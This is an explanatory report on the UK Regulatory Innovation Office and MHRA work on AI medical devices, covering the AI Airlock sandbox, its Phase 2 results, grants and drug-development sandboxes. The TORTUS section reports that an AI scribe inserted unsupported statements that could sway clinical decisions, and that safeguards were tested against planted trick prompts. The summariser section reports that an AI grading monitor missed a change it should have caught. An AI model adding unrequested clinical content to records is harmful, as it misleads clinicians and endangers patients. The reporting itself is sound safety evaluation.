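# The UK Regulatory Innovation Office's work on AI and digital technology in healthcare

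## The rules for medical AI and the creation of the office, to March 2025

The Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO, "the office") is a small unit of the UK government that helps regulators remove obstacles to new technology. Ministers set it up in October 2024 with four initial fields, including AI in healthcare. It cannot approve medical products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and the organisations it authorises to check devices do that, and in practice hospitals also decide whether to use a product. The office tries to get these bodies to work faster and coordinate with each other, so what it can achieve depends a good deal on the rules that were already in place when it was created.

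### From the maker to the hospital

The maker of a piece of software must first state what it is for. This intended purpose determines whether the software is a medical device. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover anything meant for use on people for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, and the MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024) explains that this includes software. A program that marks possible tumours on chest scans clearly qualifies, but one that only files the scans probably does not.

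The intended purpose also determines the risk class, which runs from Class I (lowest) to Class III. The MHRA does not examine devices itself, and who does depends on the class. The Regulatory Horizons Council, the expert committee that advises ministers on regulating new technology, describes the arrangement in *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence as a Medical Device* (2022). The maker of a Class I device certifies its own product. An Approved Body, an organisation authorised to check devices against UK requirements, must assess any device in a higher class.

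In April 2024 many AI products were still in the lowest risk class, so their makers could sell them without an independent check. The MHRA planned to move many of them into higher classes. That would protect patients better but send more products to the Approved Bodies for checks. The Regulatory Horizons Council had already found far too few Approved Bodies to meet demand, and it named the shortage as a cause of delay in getting AI devices to market.

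Once the software has passed, the maker registers it with the MHRA and may sell it. The maker must then monitor how the product performs and report safety incidents to the agency, a duty known as post-market surveillance. Patients and doctors can also report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

Permission to sell a device does not guarantee that the NHS will use it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether a technology is worth using in the NHS, separately from whether it is safe. Some of the people the Council consulted wanted to divide the work on bias in the same way, with the MHRA assessing whether a device is safe enough for every group of patients and NICE assessing whether it works equally well for all of them.

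After that, an NHS organisation has to decide to buy the software, and the hospital needs some assurance that it works on its own patients and equipment. The Regulatory Horizons Council described two ways to get this assurance. The hospital can run the software on scans it already holds, or run a silent trial, in which the software analyses new scans but nobody acts on the results. Both take staff time. Bringing in AI may also mean redesigning a service, and the Council thought clinicians and managers might have no capacity to do this. A firm that has satisfied the national regulator can therefore still have to wait for each hospital to decide.

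### Why changing software fits badly

The 2002 Regulations brought three European directives into UK law, the oldest from 1990. Their basic scheme is to check a product before it goes on sale. This works well for a hip implant, which doesn't change after it is certified.

Suppose the maker of the chest-scan software retrains it on new images, and it now finds more small tumours. The assessment covered only the earlier version. If each retraining needs a new assessment, hospitals keep using the worse version while the maker waits in the queue again. If it doesn't, small changes can add up until the software in use is very different from the version that was assessed. The Council had this second danger in mind when it discussed algorithms that update themselves continuously.

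One proposed solution is the predetermined change control plan. The maker sets out in advance which changes it may make and within what limits, and changes within an approved plan need no further review. By April 2024, the MHRA had published principles for such plans with its American and Canadian counterparts and intended to include the plans in future UK regulations, at first as an option for makers.

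A change control plan helps less when the software stays the same but its surroundings differ. A program trained on one population can do badly on another, and the patients missing from its training data are likely to fare worst. Since a whole national screening programme may use the same software, the Regulatory Horizons Council warned that an undetected error could harm many people for months or years. No check before sale can rule this out, which is why much of the Council's study deals with what happens afterwards.

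The people the Council interviewed thought the legislation "largely fit for purpose", but they lacked standards and guidance on how to apply it to AI, and a regulator with enough staff to write them. The Council did not conclude that the legislation was out of date, though ministers talked of outdated regulations when they later launched the office.

### The Council's study and the government's answer

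Alastair Denniston, an NHS clinician who later chaired the MHRA's National Commission on healthcare AI, led the study. His team interviewed firms, regulators and other interested groups, and asked each how the existing system fell short of being adequate and of being world-leading. The study produced 15 recommendations.

The Council wanted long-term funding for the MHRA, which in April 2024 had about three full-time staff working on AI devices and expected to have seven or eight within the year. The Council also wanted makers to prove they had dealt with bias and poor performance in new settings. It favoured light legislation, with most of the detail in guidance that regulators can revise quickly, and it wanted the UK to rely on approvals from trusted foreign regulators.

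Two of the Council's proposals are in slight tension. One would allow promising products into use sooner, perhaps through a "provisional registration", with more of the evidence gathered after deployment. The other would make active safety monitoring an essential condition of deployment. The Council needed both, because early access is defensible only if safety is monitored, and it had found very little evidence on how safe these products were outside pilot studies.

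The government took 28 months to reply. On 10 March 2025, in *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025), the health minister Baroness Merron accepted ten of the 15 recommendations and accepted the other five only "in principle".

| What the Council asked for | Why the government held back |
|---|---|
| Long-term funding for the MHRA's work on AI devices | It supported "appropriate" funding, made no long-term commitment, and cited £1 million for a pilot test scheme, the AI Airlock |
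| Evidence before deployment that a product is likely to work safely in the particular hospital | The law already requires devices to work in their intended setting; guidance would deal with local checks |
| Systems inside the NHS for updating and improving AI models | Much of this lay outside the MHRA's remit |
| A contract between hospital and maker on monitoring, with a "plan B" if the device has to go | This belonged in purchasing rules and not in device law |
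| A public register of AI devices, with each one's purpose in plain English | It had no plans to make firms publish the intended purpose; an existing database gives risk class and manufacturer |

Three of these five concern what happens inside hospitals, where the MHRA has less authority, and for these Merron offered guidance and joint projects instead of new duties. Some of the full acceptances were also weak. The government agreed to build up regulators' expertise in AI, but the MHRA was to do it "within existing resources". It agreed that manufacturers must deal with bias, saying that existing law already covered this. It also accepted faster access, pointing to a pilot scheme and to stronger surveillance rules due that June, which were probably the firmest commitment in the reply. It did not take up provisional registration.

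Generative AI had also arrived since the Council finished its work. Merron asked her officials to discuss a further review of it with the Council.

### The new office

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised an office to help regulators update their rules and speed up approvals. The government launched it as the Regulatory Innovation Office on 8 October 2024, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The office took over the Council and the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which gave grants for regulatory experiments. The government's launch announcement, *Game-changing tech to reach the public faster as dedicated new unit launched*, listed four priorities: engineering biology, space, "Artificial Intelligence and digital in healthcare", and connected and autonomous technology such as drones.

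A year later, the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) called the health priority "AI in healthcare" in its first annual report. The change looks more like shorthand than a narrower remit, because the office's chair still used the longer name in January 2026.

That chair is Lord Willetts, a former Conservative MP who was universities and science minister from 2010 to 2014. LBC reported his appointment in *Ex-Tory minister to head new Government body to bring tech to market* (2025) on 10 March 2025, the same day as Merron's reply to the Council. The reply came separately, from the health ministry, which was already leading the reform of device law with the MHRA.

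The office's powers are modest. It can give regulators money, bring them together with firms, and advise ministers, who can then write to a regulator about its priorities. It also collects complaints from companies and tries to trace each one to a particular rule or habit. Willetts wrote in a personal essay, *Regulation and innovation* (2026), that the obstacle may be an Act of Parliament or only the customary reading of a loosely worded regulation. He described one such meeting to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's inquiry, *Regulators and growth* (2026), in which start-ups and a regulator discussed what a single sentence in a schedule meant and whether the regulator could read it differently.

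The Regulatory Innovation Office cannot approve a device or overrule a regulator. Regulatory responsibility stays with the relevant department, as the science secretary Peter Kyle told Parliament in *Regulatory Innovation Office* (2024). The office also cannot suspend a rule for a trial. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can do that inside its regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing products. Willetts told the Lords that most other sandboxes do not allow this, including several that his office funds.

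### Four problems

The Regulatory Innovation Office says its task is to deal with four problems, which it takes from a 2023 review by the government's chief scientific adviser. The review listed five, but the office has merged skills with capacity. All four arise in the process the chest-scan software goes through.

The office lists capacity and skills first, and the MHRA's three staff illustrate the problem. A regulator that can barely keep up with its daily work has nobody to spare to run a sandbox. Fragmentation means that a firm must deal with several bodies whose remits overlap and whose advice may conflict. Willetts gives an example from June 2025, when NHS England told the health service that software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes was a Class I device even if it only summarised. He wrote that this "is not quite the MHRA's approach".

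Pacing is the lag of rules behind technology, although the office accepts that regulating too early also does damage. The last problem is risk aversion. A regulator that allows a harmful device will face complaints, whereas patients who would have benefited from a device that came two years late mostly never know that they missed out.

The office is better placed to deal with some of these than others. Grants pay for capacity, and meetings can reduce fragmentation. But new device law has to come from the health ministry and Parliament, and the shortage of Approved Bodies will last until more organisations apply and the MHRA accepts them.

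### Too weak, or too pushy?

When the office launched, the law firm Taylor Wessing found its status unclear and its mission "somewhat vague" in *UK government launches new Regulatory Innovation Office to reduce red tape*. At the Lords hearing in February 2026, Lord Teverson said he had hardly heard of the office before he joined the committee. He asked what means of influence it had, and whether it should sit closer to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Willetts answered that it had a small amount of money, strong backing from ministers up to the Chancellor, and the ability to widen a regulator's view. He thought it belonged in a technology department.

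In July 2026 the government broke up that department and shared out its functions. Sifted's conference profile *Lord Willetts* now places the office in the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that the break-up would bring uncertainty and a loss of focus.

*Taming Leviathan* (2026), by Kingman and Vadera, goes further than Teverson. It proposes a statutory UK Innovation Office that would combine existing initiatives with stronger powers across all sectors. The office would oversee trials under modified rules and see the reforms through where a trial succeeds. The paper also calls for a new Better Regulation Executive to cut the cost of rules from the centre of government. Ministers restored a body of that name in the October 2026 Budget. They also plan a bill that would let firms test products in controlled conditions,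 according to Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026).

Others worry about the reverse, that a body with a mission for growth will pressure regulators whose first job is safety. When Willetts praised the financial regulator's power to suspend rules, the committee's chair, Baroness Hayter, said that it might depend on whether money or safety was at risk. This seems right as far as it goes, since a bank can repay a customer but nobody can give back the months lost to a missed tumour. Willetts replied that some gains in safety are discovered only when somebody tries a different way of working, and that ministers had not asked him to make life more dangerous.

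The office says formally that it preserves "the independence of regulatory decision-making", and nothing suggests that it has tried to dictate a verdict on any medical device. But it does mean to influence what regulators work on. Willetts called it "a pressure on them". He told the Lords that the Food Standards Agency would say its test scheme for cell-cultivated food existed only because the office had worked with the agency and helped to fund the scheme. The agency had also found the money, about £1.5 million, useful as legal cover against food companies that wanted their products put first. The MHRA, with its handful of AI staff, had at least as much reason to let an outside grant determine which problem it took up next.

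## Testing AI devices with the regulator: the AI Airlock, April 2024 to March 2026

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's regulatory sandbox for AI medical devices. The agency launched it in spring 2024, about six months before ministers created the Regulatory Innovation Office, and the office became involved only in the second round. The MHRA invited applications for that round in June 2025. Its announcement, *AI breakthroughs drive expansion of ‘Airlock’ testing programme* (2025), gave the programme's new funding as £1 million and described the programme as "backed" by the office.

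The Regulatory Innovation Office gave the Airlock political support, and its parent department had a seat on the board that oversees the scheme, but according to the published accounts the office neither started the Airlock nor paid for it. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) names the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) as the funder of the second phase and mentions the office only as a supporter. In April 2026 the MHRA announced that DHSC would also fund the work that follows, at £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029.

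### How the Airlock works

An applicant needs a product that could benefit patients and the NHS, and that raises a regulatory problem ready for testing. MHRA staff interview the shortlisted firms and choose a group in which several products raise the same problem. A governance board led by clinicians approves the choice. Each firm then writes a test plan with the MHRA.

Every product goes through a simulation workshop, where regulators, clinicians, patients and other firms discuss how they would handle invented situations. Some firms also run their software, either in a closed "virtual" environment or in a "real-world" one where the results don't affect decisions about patients.

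A committee of experts advises throughout. Its members come from NICE, the NHS, the Approved Bodies and several other regulators, including those for data protection and care quality. Bringing these bodies together directly addresses the fragmentation that the office complains of.

Firms that take part in the AI Airlock still have to follow the ordinary route to market, because taking part does not count as approval. In *AI Airlock Background* (2025), the MHRA says the programme does not aim to guarantee conformity with the rules. The MHRA publishes what it learns, but these reports are not formal guidance.

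The pilot ran until March 2025 with four products. Philips tested software that drafts the conclusion of a radiology report, and OncoFlow tested a tool for planning cancer care. Automedica looked at language models that draw answers from a verified library, and Newton's Tree offered a service for monitoring other AI products in hospitals. A Philips developer said weekly access to the regulator was "almost unheard of".

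The pilot suggested that tying a model's answers to verified information reduces errors, and that clinicians need better explanations of the software's recommendations. It also showed a need to monitor for over-reliance on products once they are in use. The MHRA published these results in October 2025, more than six months after the pilot ended, alongside *AI tools that could detect diseases earlier selected for next phase*.

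Phase 2 focused on three remaining problems. The MHRA did not know how to hold a product to its intended purpose when the software could do more than its maker planned. It also lacked a settled way to manage updates and monitor their effects, and was unsure how to measure the performance of AI-powered laboratory tests.

### Seven products out of 51

Phase 2 ran from April 2025 to March 2026, although some analysis continued until May. It drew 51 applications, about three-quarters of them from micro and small businesses, and the MHRA accepted seven.

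| Product | What it does | Question | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Drafts notes from consultations | Intended purpose | Simulated and real consultations; workshop |
| Nu, by Numan | Coaches people on a weight-loss programme | Intended purpose | Workshop only |
| Safe Summarisation, by NHS England | Summarises hospital notes | Changes and surveillance | Artificial notes; workshop |
| Eye2Gene | Predicts which gene causes an inherited eye disease | Changes and surveillance | Workshop only |
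| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by suspicion of cancer | Changes and surveillance | Workshop only |
| PANProfiler Colorectal, by Panakeia | Finds a DNA-repair fault from slides of bowel cancer | Laboratory tests | Slides from 791 patients; workshop |
| Octopath, by University College London | Counts dividing cells in slides of cancer | Laboratory tests | Workshop only |

The programme report describes the testing by all three firms that ran their software as "real-world", but it uses that term for old and artificial data too. The firms claim less in their own accounts, which appear in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). Only TORTUS used consultations from current clinical practice.

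### When does a scribe become something else?

TORTUS is an ambient scribe, software that drafts notes using a large language model. Such models generate text by predicting likely words, and they sometimes add statements that nobody made, known as hallucinations. During the trial, TORTUS was a Class I device, certified by its own maker.

The company wanted to know how often its notes drifted from recording care into influencing it. It split each note into short pieces and checked whether the transcript supported each one. If it didn't, a second language model judged whether the piece could change a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. The company counted a note as having drifted if it contained at least one such piece.

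Some of the examples are more serious than they first appear. In one simulated case, the note said the clinician had advised the patient to seek help if symptoms got worse, but the clinician had never said this. Another note stated that the patient had no exposure to asbestos at work. A doctor who later relied on it might not consider a lung disease caused by the patient's job.

TORTUS tested two safeguards. The Shell compares the draft with the transcript and removes or rewrites unsupported statements. The Context Guardrail screens what users type to block requests such as one for a likely diagnosis.

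| Safeguards in use | Simulated notes with drift | Real notes with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell accounted for most of the improvement. The Guardrail helped in the simulations, where every consultation included a prompt the company had planted to trick the scribe. It had no statistically significant effect on notes from real consultations, where clinicians rarely try to do this.

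A single unsupported sentence could put a long note in the 39%, so the figure doesn't mean that the scribe diagnosed somebody in 39% of consultations. In an average real note, only 2.9% of the pieces drifted, or 1.3% with both safeguards on. A language model made these judgements. The company had hoped to write the scoring questions with experts at the workshop, but the workshop did not get that far. The company also reported no figures for what the notes left out, and omissions could be just as dangerous.

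An AI scribe whose output drifts usually does not become a different device in law, because a hallucination is a fault that the maker must control rather than part of the scribe's intended purpose. This may change if the maker designs the scribe to influence decisions, or knowingly tolerates outputs that influence them.

Suppose a patient mentions tiredness and heavy periods. An AI scribe that records this is taking notes, and under the MHRA's current guidance it can also suggest a code for tiredness if a clinician reviews it. If the maker adds a feature that suggests iron deficiency and a blood test when the doctor has mentioned neither, the scribe is supporting a clinical decision. It must then meet the rules for medical devices, probably in Class IIa, and an Approved Body would have to assess it.

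Numan brought a similar problem with its product Nu. Nu gives general advice on diet and exercise, and the company considers it a wellbeing product. The workshop looked at four hypothetical versions, each using more personal data than the last. Participants were comfortable with general coaching, but much less so once Nu explained a patient's own blood results. Disclaimers made little difference to them when they could see what the product did. They did not find an exact line between a wellbeing product and a medical device, and there may not be one, because "your haemoglobin is low" and "you appear to have iron deficiency anaemia" can both lead the same person to go to a pharmacy.

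### The argument over scribes

As Willetts had noticed, NHS England and the MHRA took different views of scribes. NHS England required suppliers to register their scribes as Class I medical devices before joining its list. On 29 July 2026 the MHRA stated in its guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), that a product intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review is not a medical device. NHS England, which had also worked on the guidance, wrote to NHS trusts about it the same day in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026).

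In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the ruling's clarity, but the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objected to the departure from the earlier NHS requirement. Critics in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* argued that the ruling puts patients at risk because it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. Even under the old guidance, clinicians had little help in checking a supplier's claims about its regulatory status, according to the preprint *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*.

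TORTUS, by contrast, obtained a Class IIa certificate in June 2026. In the company's *How to buy AVT* (2026), its chief executive advises NHS buyers to choose a Class IIa scribe. He declares a considerable interest, since TORTUS's scribe was the first to get that certificate.

The MHRA's reading fits the law, which classifies devices by intended purpose, but the critics' concern about its effect is reasonable. A month earlier, the agency had published evidence that a fifth of one maker's notes contained drift even with both safeguards on. If a scribe isn't a medical device, its maker has no duty under device law to look for such errors or report them. HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026) quotes the MHRA's advice that users "should carefully consider" what safe deployment requires. The Phase 2 report recommends wider arrangements for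 products outside the device rules, but addresses this to "all Stakeholders" without making any particular body responsible.

The expert committee also pointed out that nobody verifies the intended purpose of a Class I product, the lowest-risk class of medical device, when it enters the market. It suggested publishing statements of intended purpose, which the government had declined to require in March 2025. The programme report recommends that the MHRA consider the idea.

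### Planning for change

A predetermined change control plan must state which updates a maker may introduce, what evidence each update needs, which results would block it, and how to return to the earlier version. The MHRA concluded that such plans work best as part of surveillance, and that the measurements used to track the device in use should also determine whether an update goes ahead.

NHS England tried this with Safe Summarisation, which drafts summaries of hospital stays for clinicians to check. The tool depends on a language model that its supplier may change or withdraw. NHS England therefore replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran both on artificial patient notes. The newer model's summaries were more complete and concise but less readable. The monitoring detected the difference, as intended, but a person still had to decide whether it mattered.

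The monitoring did worse in a second test, failing to detect an unfamiliar disease that NHS England had introduced into the notes. The summarising model could infer enough from the surrounding text to keep summarising, and the grading model had no more information about the disease than the summarising model did. The scores fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other clues. NHS England also had not calibrated the grading model. It concluded that the plan was plausible but unproven in live conditions.

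UK law had no formal provision for these plans during the tests. Draft regulations appeared while the firms were writing up their tests, but they cover only products that an Approved Body oversees. NHS England intends to self-certify Safe Summarisation as a Class I device, so the regulations would not cover the most detailed plan in the Airlock. This may matter little to NHS England, since it does not need an Approved Body to clear its updates, but it also means that no Approved Body would check the plan.

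For both of the other products in this group, it was hard to say which changes would be too large. At present a clinician may confirm DeepX AI's results before the patient hears them. Removing that step would change the risk even though the software stayed the same. DeepX also wanted to correct weaker performance on skin tones that are rare in UK data. The workshop did not settle whether foreign or artificial images would be good enough for that.

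Eye2Gene covers 63 genes, and its developers hope to add more. One idea was to name all 300 or so relevant genes in the intended purpose from the start and validate the rest later. Participants were wary of such broad claims without supporting data. They disagreed about whether retraining creates a new device and found Eye2Gene's plan needed much more detail on decision-making.

### Laboratory tests

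PANProfiler, which is already on the market, examines ordinary microscope slides for a fault in DNA repair that otherwise takes an extra laboratory test to find. Among 791 patients from a Leeds hospital, it detected 97.9% of cases with the fault and correctly cleared 93.8% of those without it. But because only 12% of cases had the fault, about 29% of its positive results were false alarms. It gave a definite answer in 80% of cases, and the rest would still need the laboratory test.

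Panakeia also compared two versions of the product. The update raised the share of definite answers from 54% to 81% and barely changed sensitivity. The company found no clear rule on whether an improvement like this needs a new assessment, and said manufacturers often resubmit everything to be safe. Workshop participants thought the change could count as minor if the intended purpose stayed the same and someone tracked how small changes add up.

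Octopath found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and a chemical stain supported many of the extra finds. Judging the software by its agreement with pathologists could therefore count correct detections as errors. Participants were open to using the stain, or patients' survival, as further evidence, but the Approved Bodies still expected clinical evidence for each new type of tissue. The Octopath figures were material for discussion and do not validate the product.

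### Will people keep checking?

Most of these products rely on a clinician to catch mistakes. The MHRA concluded that this protection may weaken as users come to trust a device. Workshop participants expected doctors who rarely see an error to start reading less carefully. In TORTUS's real notes, with both safeguards on, only 1.1% of the pieces lacked support from the transcript or the clinician's added context.

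In an invented example, a scribe makes 100 errors a month. Its users catch 90 of them at first, but only 50 a year later. The number of errors that reach patients' records has risen from 10 to 50 a month, although the software is as good as before.

The concern is reasonable, but the Airlock did not measure the effect. NHS England planned a test of over-reliance but set it aside because it lacked time and an established group of users. A related project tracked how much clinicians edited the drafts. Fewer edits might mean that the clinicians were tired or that the drafts were better, and the amount of editing alone is not enough to tell which. The MHRA now recommends that manufacturers monitor whether human checks remain meaningful, and that the MHRA write guidance on how to prove this.

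It is also unclear how good the software has to be. Some committee members wanted fewer than one error in 100 from automatic transcription. Clinicians replied that they couldn't promise 99% accuracy themselves. A wrong drug dose matters far more than a misspelt street name, so participants favoured a measure that combines how often errors happen with how serious they are.

### Changes that count

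The same problem affects the thresholds that trigger action in a change plan. A statistical test shows whether chance could easily explain a difference, not whether the difference would hurt anybody. A harmless difference can be statistically significant in a very large sample, and a harmful one can fail to reach significance in a very small sample.

Here is an example with invented figures. A cancer detector's sensitivity falls from 92% to 91.5%, with 100,000 cancers in each period. If nothing had really changed, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 20,000 times, so the monitoring raises an alarm over half a percentage point. At a small clinic with 100 cancers in each period, sensitivity falls from 92% to 87%, which means five more missed cancers in every 100. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four, so the usual test does not detect the fall.

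Eye2Gene is closer to the small clinic because the diseases it assesses are rare. Genetic tests are also inconclusive in over 40% of cases, so there is often no confirmed answer to check its prediction against. A maker that waits for statistical proof that a product is failing could leave it in use for a long time. The MHRA wants makers to justify their thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds, and to monitor groups of patients separately where a good average might hide poor results.

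### What the participants thought

The MHRA hired a research agency, Woodnewton, to evaluate Phase 2. Participants liked the scheme and valued being able to talk openly with the regulator. Some found the workshops too theoretical, or thought that people with more regulatory expertise dominated them. The engagement period lasted six months, but technical experts wanted six to 12 months for testing alone.

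The most consistent request was for clearer guidance for everybody. One participant said the "real value" would come when the lessons became guidance and regulation. This criticism is fair, because after two years the MHRA had given eleven firms close attention and the rest of the industry reports that did not have the status of guidance. On its *AI Airlock* page, the MHRA now promises more tangible results from a third phase, which opened in October 2026.

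Woodnewton studied how well the programme ran and what people thought of it, which cannot show whether patients got better products or got them sooner. Seven products are too few to represent medical AI, and the MHRA chose them because they raised difficult questions. Four were never run in a trial, and the firms behind the other three did their own testing and analysis. TORTUS's error rates may be better or worse than those of other scribes. Its new certificate came from Scarlet, an Approved Body, and without a similar firm outside the Airlock for comparison, nobody can say whether taking part helped.

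## Grants, joint advice and further test schemes, October 2025 to summer 2026

The Regulatory Innovation Office had two funds of its own, although it did not pay for the Airlock. The Regulators' Pioneer Fund gives regulators and local authorities money for experiments, and the newer AI Capability Fund pays regulators to try out AI. Both cover every sector, so healthcare projects competed with projects on film ratings, flood maps and robots that de-ice pavements.

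In May 2025 the office's parent department set aside about £5.5 million for the Pioneer Fund's fourth round (*Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 4*, 2025). By October the round had grown to £8.9 million for 16 projects, which the government listed in *Government cuts red tape to revolutionise public services with cutting-edge tech*. The AI Capability Fund offered up to £3.6 million. About £2.6 million of the combined £12.5 million (21%) went to four health projects.

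| Project | Recipient | Grant | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools for staff who assess medicines | MHRA | £1,000,000 | Pioneer |
| Predicting interactions between heart medicines | MHRA | £859,650 | AI Capability |
| AI note-taking during inspections | Care Quality Commission | £488,778 | Pioneer |
| Synthetic patient data in clinical trials | MHRA | £259,250 | Pioneer |

Health accounts for a fifth of the Pioneer Fund's spending in this round. The share would rise to over a quarter under a broader definition of health that included drones carrying medicines around Argyll and Bute and a public panel on technology that connects to the brain.

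Three of the four projects concern medicines and one concerns inspections. None deals with how AI medical devices reach the market. An earlier round had paid for MHRA research on making AI devices explainable, but by October 2025 the office had chosen drug development as its next focus in health. That choice may have been reasonable, since the health ministry was already paying for the Airlock and leading the reform of device law.

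### Help for the MHRA's own staff

The largest health grant went to ARISE, a programme in which the MHRA tries out AI tools on its own work. The MHRA announced ARISE and its two other projects in *Side effects from drug interactions to be predicted by AI* (2025). The ARISE tools should help staff advise companies, assess proposed clinical trials and decide whether to license medicines. The MHRA expects faster and more consistent work, and says that people will make all final decisions.

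As with the Airlock products, this safeguard may weaken once users come to trust the software. An assessor who reads an AI summary of a trial application may not notice a risk that the summary leaves out. The MHRA could test this by giving assessors old applications, with and without the tool, and comparing what they miss as well as how long they take. The MHRA does not appear to have published any results from ARISE, although Pioneer Fund projects had to end by 30 September 2026.

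The MHRA reports that it now approves clinical trials in less than half the time it used to take. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved, says MHRA* describes two AI tools the agency uses. One helps assessors find common problems in past applications, and the other checks manufacturing documents. It is unclear whether ARISE paid for either. The MHRA also runs its review at the same time as the Health Research Authority's ethical review, which could shorten approvals without any AI.

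### Evidence about medicines

About one in seven people in England regularly receive prescriptions for five or more medicines, and some combinations cause harm. The MHRA is working with the company PhaSER Biomedical and the University of Dundee to find harmful combinations of heart medicines. Software searches anonymised NHS records for signs that drugs behave differently when patients take them together. The researchers then check these signs in the laboratory, using models that mimic how the human body processes drugs.

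The laboratory work is necessary because records can be misleading. Doctors may add a second heart drug when a patient is getting worse, so patients on both drugs will go into hospital more often even if the drugs do not interact. A laboratory test can show whether one drug changes how the body breaks down the other, but not how many patients this harms.

The MHRA hopes to eventually have a tool that doctors can use when they prescribe. Such software would probably be a medical device, so the agency would be helping to develop a type of product it regulates.

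The smallest grant pays for a trial of synthetic data, which is made up of computer-generated patient records that resemble real ones. The MHRA will use these records in research on cancer, inflammatory bowel disease and rare childhood seizure conditions. Synthetic data is attractive for diseases so rare that an ordinary trial cannot find enough patients. The Pioneer Fund had already supported similar work, according to the UK government's *New funding for regulators to cut red tape*.

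Artificial patient data can make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose that 12 out of 20 children with a rare condition improve on a new drug. The true rate of improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 81%. A computer model trained on data from these 20 children then generates 200 artificial patients, of whom 120 improve. An analyst who counted them as real patients would narrow the range to between 53% and 67%, without any new evidence about the drug.

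Synthetic data can add information if it draws on other patients, such as children who had the same condition in the past and did not take the drug. The regulator must judge whether those children were similar enough for a fair comparison. The MHRA's project includes a sandbox to turn its findings on these questions into policy.

### Scribes for inspectors

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and care services in England, used its grant to try an ambient scribe in inspections. The CQC hoped to reduce paperwork, gather better evidence and reach its goal of 9,000 inspections by September 2026. It moved the pilot's planned start from January to the end of February. The CQC chose 30 inspectors to use Magic Notes, made by Beam, for three months in a small sample of inspections. It promised to tell providers in advance and let them opt out.

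A scribe that only records inspections is not a medical device, because its notes have no medical purpose. Its mistakes could still count against a hospital, for example if a manager says that staff check the emergency drugs every week and the software writes "every month". Staff may also be less frank about problems when software is recording what they say. The opt-out is fair to providers, but it makes this effect harder to study, because the people most uneasy about the software may refuse it.

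As the three months ended, the CQC asked providers for their views in a survey, *Use of Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) in Health and Social Care* (2026). It does not appear to have published results from the pilot.

### The medicines sandbox

On 9 June 2026 the science minister, Lord Vallance, announced a new sandbox for AI in drug development. The office is helping to fund it, and the MHRA (2026) will run it. The first phase will test up to five AI methods for predicting how the body absorbs and processes a medicine and whether it may cause harm. The MHRA also wants to make better use of clinical data on people whom studies often leave out, such as children and older people. The government hopes the work will reduce animal testing.

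According to the Regulatory Innovation Office, 90% of drugs fail in clinical trials, and toxicity causes about 30% of those failures. So out of 100 drugs, about 27 fail because they are toxic, 63 fail for other reasons and 10 succeed. A tool that identified 80% of the toxic drugs and correctly cleared 80% of the others would catch about 22 of the 27 toxic drugs and miss five. It would also wrongly flag two of the ten drugs that would have succeeded.

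Whether this is a good exchange depends on what the company does with the warning. An extra laboratory test is fairly cheap, but if the company abandons every drug the tool flags, patients lose two useful medicines.

The MHRA wants to find out how reliable these tools are and whether they can support decisions about safety. Its announcement set no standard for when a prediction would count as evidence. A sensible standard would depend on the use. A company deciding which of 50 compounds to study first can tolerate many errors. If it wants to skip an animal study or set a dose for children, it should have to show that the tool correctly predicted results outside its training data, for similar drugs and patients.

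Alastair Denniston, who chairs the MHRA's National Commission on healthcare AI, said the sandbox would help people understand "what good evidence looks like". The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, which represents drug companies, hoped for a step towards a "safe harbour" in which companies could develop models that meet the regulator's requirements.

The amount of harm to prevent is also uncertain, because the MHRA has given conflicting figures. In October 2025 it said that side effects cause around one in six hospital admissions in England. In June 2026 it said that adverse drug reactions send about 250,000 people in the UK to hospital each year. If both figures were right, England would have only about 1.5 million admissions a year, but it has several times that number.

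The agency planned to start designing the sandbox with companies and researchers in summer 2026. In July, the government said in its *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) that the office and the MHRA were working together on the sandbox, but reported no tests.

### Between approval and the NHS

A product that satisfies the safety rules still needs a favourable view from NICE. In April 2026 the MHRA and NICE introduced a joint advice service with a single point of entry, and parallel decisions for suitable products. The government expects this to cut three to six months from the average time a product takes to get through both processes.

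Joint advice can save time because the two bodies need different evidence. A trial may satisfy the MHRA that a drug is safe and effective without comparing it with the treatment the NHS already uses, but NICE may want that comparison. A company that learns this early can plan one trial for both. Parallel decisions save further time because NICE does not have to wait for the MHRA to finish.

The government says that medical technologies will benefit as well as medicines, but the guidance it links to is for medicines. The scheme also suits devices less well because the MHRA licenses medicines itself but does not assess devices, so NICE has no MHRA device approval to work alongside. Faster national decisions would not shorten the wait for each hospital to decide. The saving of three to six months is a forecast, and the government does not mention the office having a role in achieving it.

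Two other schemes are more clearly relevant to devices. London Region I is for up to ten device makers in live NHS settings, which could supply evidence that the main Airlock mostly lacked. The MHRA also has a mental health Airlock with NICE. The government mentioned neither scheme in its July 2026 summary of the office's health work.

### Permission to suspend the rules

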